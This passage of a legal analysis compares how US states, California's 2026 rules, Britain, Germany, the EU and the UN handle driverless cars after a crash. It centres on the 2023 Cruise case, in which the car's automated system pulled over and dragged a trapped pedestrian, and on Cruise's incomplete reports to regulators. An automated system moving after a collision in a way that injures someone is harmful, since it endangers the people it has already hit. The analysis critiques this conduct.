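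Other states consider the driver's duties met if the company takes certain steps. The Georgia Code's *Accidents Involving Operation of Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) requires the car to remain at the scene and the car or its operator to contact the police promptly with the necessary information. The Arizona Legislature's *Duty to give information and assistance* requires someone to alert the police and make the owner's details available.

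The North Carolina General Assembly's *G.S. 20-401* goes further and requires the company to call for medical help if appropriate. After a crash serious enough to report, the car must also stay until the parties have its registration and insurance details and "a law enforcement officer authorizes the vehicle to be removed".

| State | Who is responsible | What happens to the duty to help the injured |
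|---|---|---|
| Texas | The vehicle or a person acting for it, with citations going to the owner or authorized company | The ordinary duty applies |
| Iowa | The owner | The ordinary duty applies as far as possible |
| South Dakota | The owner | The ordinary duty applies |
| Georgia | The company, if it doesn't meet the conditions | Met if the car stays and the police are told |
| Arizona | The company, if it doesn't meet the conditions | Met if the police are told and the owner's details are available |
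| North Carolina | The company, if it doesn't meet the conditions | Someone must call for medical help if appropriate |

Arizona's rule protects injured people the least. A human driver who fails to give reasonable assistance commits a felony, but a robotaxi company can satisfy the same section without calling an ambulance if it contacts the police and makes the owner's details available. The police would usually send medical help if they knew somebody was hurt, but the section does not require the company to tell them.

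None of these laws clearly covers what the Cruise car did. It came to rest about 20 feet from its first stop and stayed there, so in the ordinary sense it remained at the scene. In Arizona or Georgia, Cruise's greater legal problem might have been that nobody at the company appears to have called 911.

North Carolina comes closest to specifying who may release the car. But its rule covers removing the car from the scene, and a company could argue that pulling over to the curb isn't removal. The rule is also a condition for legal protection, so a company that breaks it loses that protection and faces the ordinary duties.

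West Virginia Code's *Duties following crashes involving fully autonomous vehicles* and the Louisiana Legislature's *Reporting an accident* (2019), which covers only commercial vehicles, also focus on staying at the scene and reporting the crash.

A state can make someone legally responsible for a driverless car and still be unable to act quickly. Texas can immediately suspend a company's authorization if the company fails to supply updated documents, but if a car is unsafe and endangers the public, the state must first give the company notice and a reasonable time to correct the problem. A company whose cars had dragged someone could therefore keep operating in Texas while it worked on a fix, unless it stopped voluntarily or another authority intervened.

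### California's rules from 2026

California adopted a major revision of its rules for driverless cars on April 28, 2026, which the California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company applying for a permit must now describe its safety case to the DMV, including a part on "Post Crash Vehicle Response, Data Collection and Analysis".

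Despite that heading, the required contents are mostly about the company, which must describe how it communicates about the crash, supports the people involved and manages the data. It does not have to state when the car may move.

The DMV could still raise the question under a broader requirement. A safety case must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The danger of Cruise's pullover was that it could exacerbate an injury, and a company that has not analyzed movement after a collision would struggle to show that it meets this standard.

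California requires that remote assistants be able to immobilize the car and keep it stopped in its path. They must also be able to follow responders' instructions, which helps once responders arrive. During a traffic stop or vehicle inspection, remote assistants may not make the car move unless a police officer tells them to. The rules do not extend this ban to the minutes between a crash and the arrival of the police, when a pedestrian may be trapped under the car.

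Since July 1, 2026, the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* has required robotaxi companies to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. Responders near the car must also be able to reach remote staff by voice within 30 seconds.

This is a large improvement on what happened during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). But a 30-second deadline would not have prevented the dragging, which ended less than nine seconds after first contact.

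Remote assistants need a valid driver's license, and the DMV has confirmed to the Assembly that a foreign license counts. A remote assistant in another country could therefore decide whether a car in San Francisco may move after a crash.

The police can now issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car violates a traffic law. The officer has to record the alleged violation, when and where it happened, and that the car was driving itself. The company then has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can ask for the car's data and video.

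The notice carries no specified penalty. In *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, Koopman told ABC7 News that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, and that what matters is what happens as a result. He saw some validity in the argument that keeping count could be enough to change a company's behavior. A more basic limit after a crash is that the officer has to observe the alleged violation. On October 2, responders arrived several minutes after the pullover had ended.

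The DMV has stronger powers over permits. Under the earlier rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in August 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. It can now impose fleet cuts, restrict when or where a company operates, or require a person in the car. It can also suspend a permit immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented safety information.

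Some of the data requirements give companies more reason to have a car clear the road after a crash than stay where it is. A company must report every quarter on cars that stopped in a traffic lane and needed a person to retrieve or drive them. No similar report covers cars that moved after a collision. The crash recorder that California requires must save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before the impact, but it doesn't have to save any from after. Cruise's logs covered the dragging, but a recorder that met only the state's minimum would not have.

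### Stopping at once and clearing the road

In California, a driver must stop at the scene of a crash if someone is injured. If the crash damaged only property, the driver must stop at the nearest place that won't block traffic or endanger other motorists, as the California Legislature's *AB 1532* (2014) summarized the law at the time. Where to stop therefore depends on whether anyone is hurt, which is hard for software to determine in the first second.

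Cruise's pullover looks like what the law requires after a crash that causes only property damage. But Cruise also used it after some impacts with vulnerable road users, when an injury is likely.

Official advice to human drivers can conflict in the same way. In a leaflet, the California DMV tells drivers to stop after a collision and to move their vehicle out of the traffic lane if it still works. It also tells them not to move an injured person who isn't in danger, because moving someone incorrectly often makes an injury worse. When a person is under the car, a driver can't follow both instructions, since moving the car moves the person. A human driver would be expected to notice this and leave the car where it is.

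A short automatic pullover probably doesn't violate the duty to stop. A prosecutor could argue that the Cruise car's first stop, which lasted 0.05 seconds, was too brief to count. But the car then stopped again nearby and stayed. In a decision that Alexi quotes, California's Supreme Court described the offense under section 20001 as "fleeing the scene of an injury accident", and a car that pulls over to the curb isn't fleeing. The prosecutor's argument would be stronger if the car had driven several blocks.

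The injured person would have a better case in a civil claim for negligence, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care. Exponent conceded that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating, which would be useful evidence for that claim.

Staying put could break the other rule. Suppose a robotaxi touches a parked car, detects a possible collision with a person and waits in the lane for a minute. If nobody was hurt, the rule required it to stop somewhere that didn't block traffic.

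The DMV's rules offer a defense for waiting briefly to rule out a trapped pedestrian. They require the ADS to obey the Vehicle Code "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of its occupants or other road users, and such a wait fits that exception well. A company might also try to use the exception to justify a pullover, but it would have to explain why the car needed to move before anyone had checked for a trapped pedestrian.

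The DMV also requires companies to describe how a car will stop safely after its ADS fails, including by moving away from active lanes "to the extent practicable". This requirement covers system failures, and the Cruise car had none when it hit the pedestrian. A designer could still read it as a general preference for clearing the lane, so the DMV should state that it does not apply when someone may be under the car.

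### Rules in Europe and at the United Nations

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes companies legally responsible for how a self-driving vehicle behaves. An "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for the technology, and a licensed operator oversees journeys on which nobody in the vehicle could take over. The Act has no specific rule on moving the vehicle after a collision. Regulations and license conditions will supply most of the detail, and the government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

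The Act's general standard may be more useful than a detailed rule. The safety principles under it must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A careful driver who had just hit someone would find out where that person was before moving, so Cruise's pullover would probably have fallen short. But section 170 of Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 still requires "the driver" to stop and exchange details, and the government will need to clarify who does this when the car is empty.

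German law requires a human "technical supervisor" for autonomous vehicles. This person can switch off the vehicle's driving function remotely and approve maneuvers it proposes. If the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition (MRC), the supervisor must immediately contact any passengers and take the steps needed to keep traffic safe.

Germany's definition of an MRC is also broader than the one in J3016. The vehicle must stop in the safest possible place and aim to keep its occupants, other road users and third parties as safe as possible. That includes anyone the vehicle has already hit, but the requirement to find the safest place could still lead it to move.

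Germany's ordinary traffic code deals more directly with the conflict between stopping and clearing the road. Section 34 requires anyone involved in an accident to stop immediately, secure the traffic, check the consequences of the accident and help the injured. If the damage is minor, they must also pull aside promptly. A robotaxi that followed this section would have no reason to pull over after hitting a pedestrian, unless it wrongly classified the accident as minor.

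Leaving the scene is a crime under section 142 of the German Criminal Code, which applies to people whose conduct may have contributed to the accident. Software cannot commit a crime. The section might cover a technical supervisor who had approved a maneuver, but might not cover one who had no part in the vehicle's decision.

| Rules | What the vehicle must do after a collision | Who may let it move again |
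|---|---|---|
| Britain's 2024 Act | No specific rule in the Act | Left to regulations and licenses |
| Germany's autonomous driving law | No separate rule for collisions, but a broad definition of the MRC | A supervisor can approve maneuvers |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Aim to stop and reach an MRC | Self-checks, an operator or both |
| UN regulation of 2026 | Guidance still under discussion | Guidance still under discussion |

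The EU regulation has the clearest instruction to stop, but it is a rule for approving vehicle designs. It determines what a manufacturer must build and leaves the duties of people at the scene to each country's traffic law.

The UN regulation cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, when the period for objections closes. Countries that adopt it could still use their own traffic laws to require a check for injured people. That would limit the effect of the proposed guidance on moving the vehicle before anyone has verified its automated driving system.

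### What Cruise left out of its reports

Regulators penalized Cruise mainly for how it reported the crash. On October 3, 2023, the day after the crash, Cruise met with several agencies. According to the DMV, the video it saw that day ended at the car's first stop, and Cruise did not mention that the car then pulled over. The DMV said it learned of the pullover from another agency and received the full video on October 13. Cruise replied that it had shown the DMV the complete video at the first meeting.

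The Quinn Emanuel report partly supports each side. It found that Cruise had tried to play the full video to regulators but that "internet connectivity issues" had probably kept some of them from seeing it properly. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that this seems to refer to one employee's home connection. Cruise's staff had intended to rely on the video to show the dragging and did not describe it aloud. So even on Cruise's account, the DMV could learn the most important fact about the crash only by noticing it in the video.

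The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Its two main grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The Assembly's 2026 paper incorrectly calls this suspension a revocation. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver.

Cruise's written reports are harder to defend because a faulty connection could not explain what they left out. NHTSA requires a report soon after a serious crash and an update ten days later. Neither of Cruise's first two reports mentioned the dragging. Cruise included it in its 30-day report, and Smith points out that General Motors had urged it to.

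On September 30, 2024, NHTSA announced a binding settlement with Cruise, called a consent order. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty, submit a plan for improving its reporting, and accept closer oversight for at least two years. The company described the settlement as a step forward under new leadership.

On November 14, 2024, Cruise resolved the criminal case through a deferred prosecution agreement, admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreeing to pay a $500,000 fine. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps to the terms, in this case for three years. The CPUC had approved a separate $112,500 settlement in June 2024.

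The admission weakens the more generous reading of Cruise's conduct. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel's lawyers, who were still reviewing documents, blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an adversarial attitude to regulators. They did not find that staff had set out to hide the dragging from regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

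Cruise also never corrected its first public statement, which left out the dragging. Its head of communications said Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Smith considers this the worst part of the affair and concludes that at some point Cruise began to mislead the public intentionally. The federal penalties did not cover what Cruise told the public, because NHTSA's reporting order applies only to what companies tell the agency.

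Cruise's two federal payments, which totaled $2 million, were for what it had failed to report, not for designing a car that could drive off with a person underneath.
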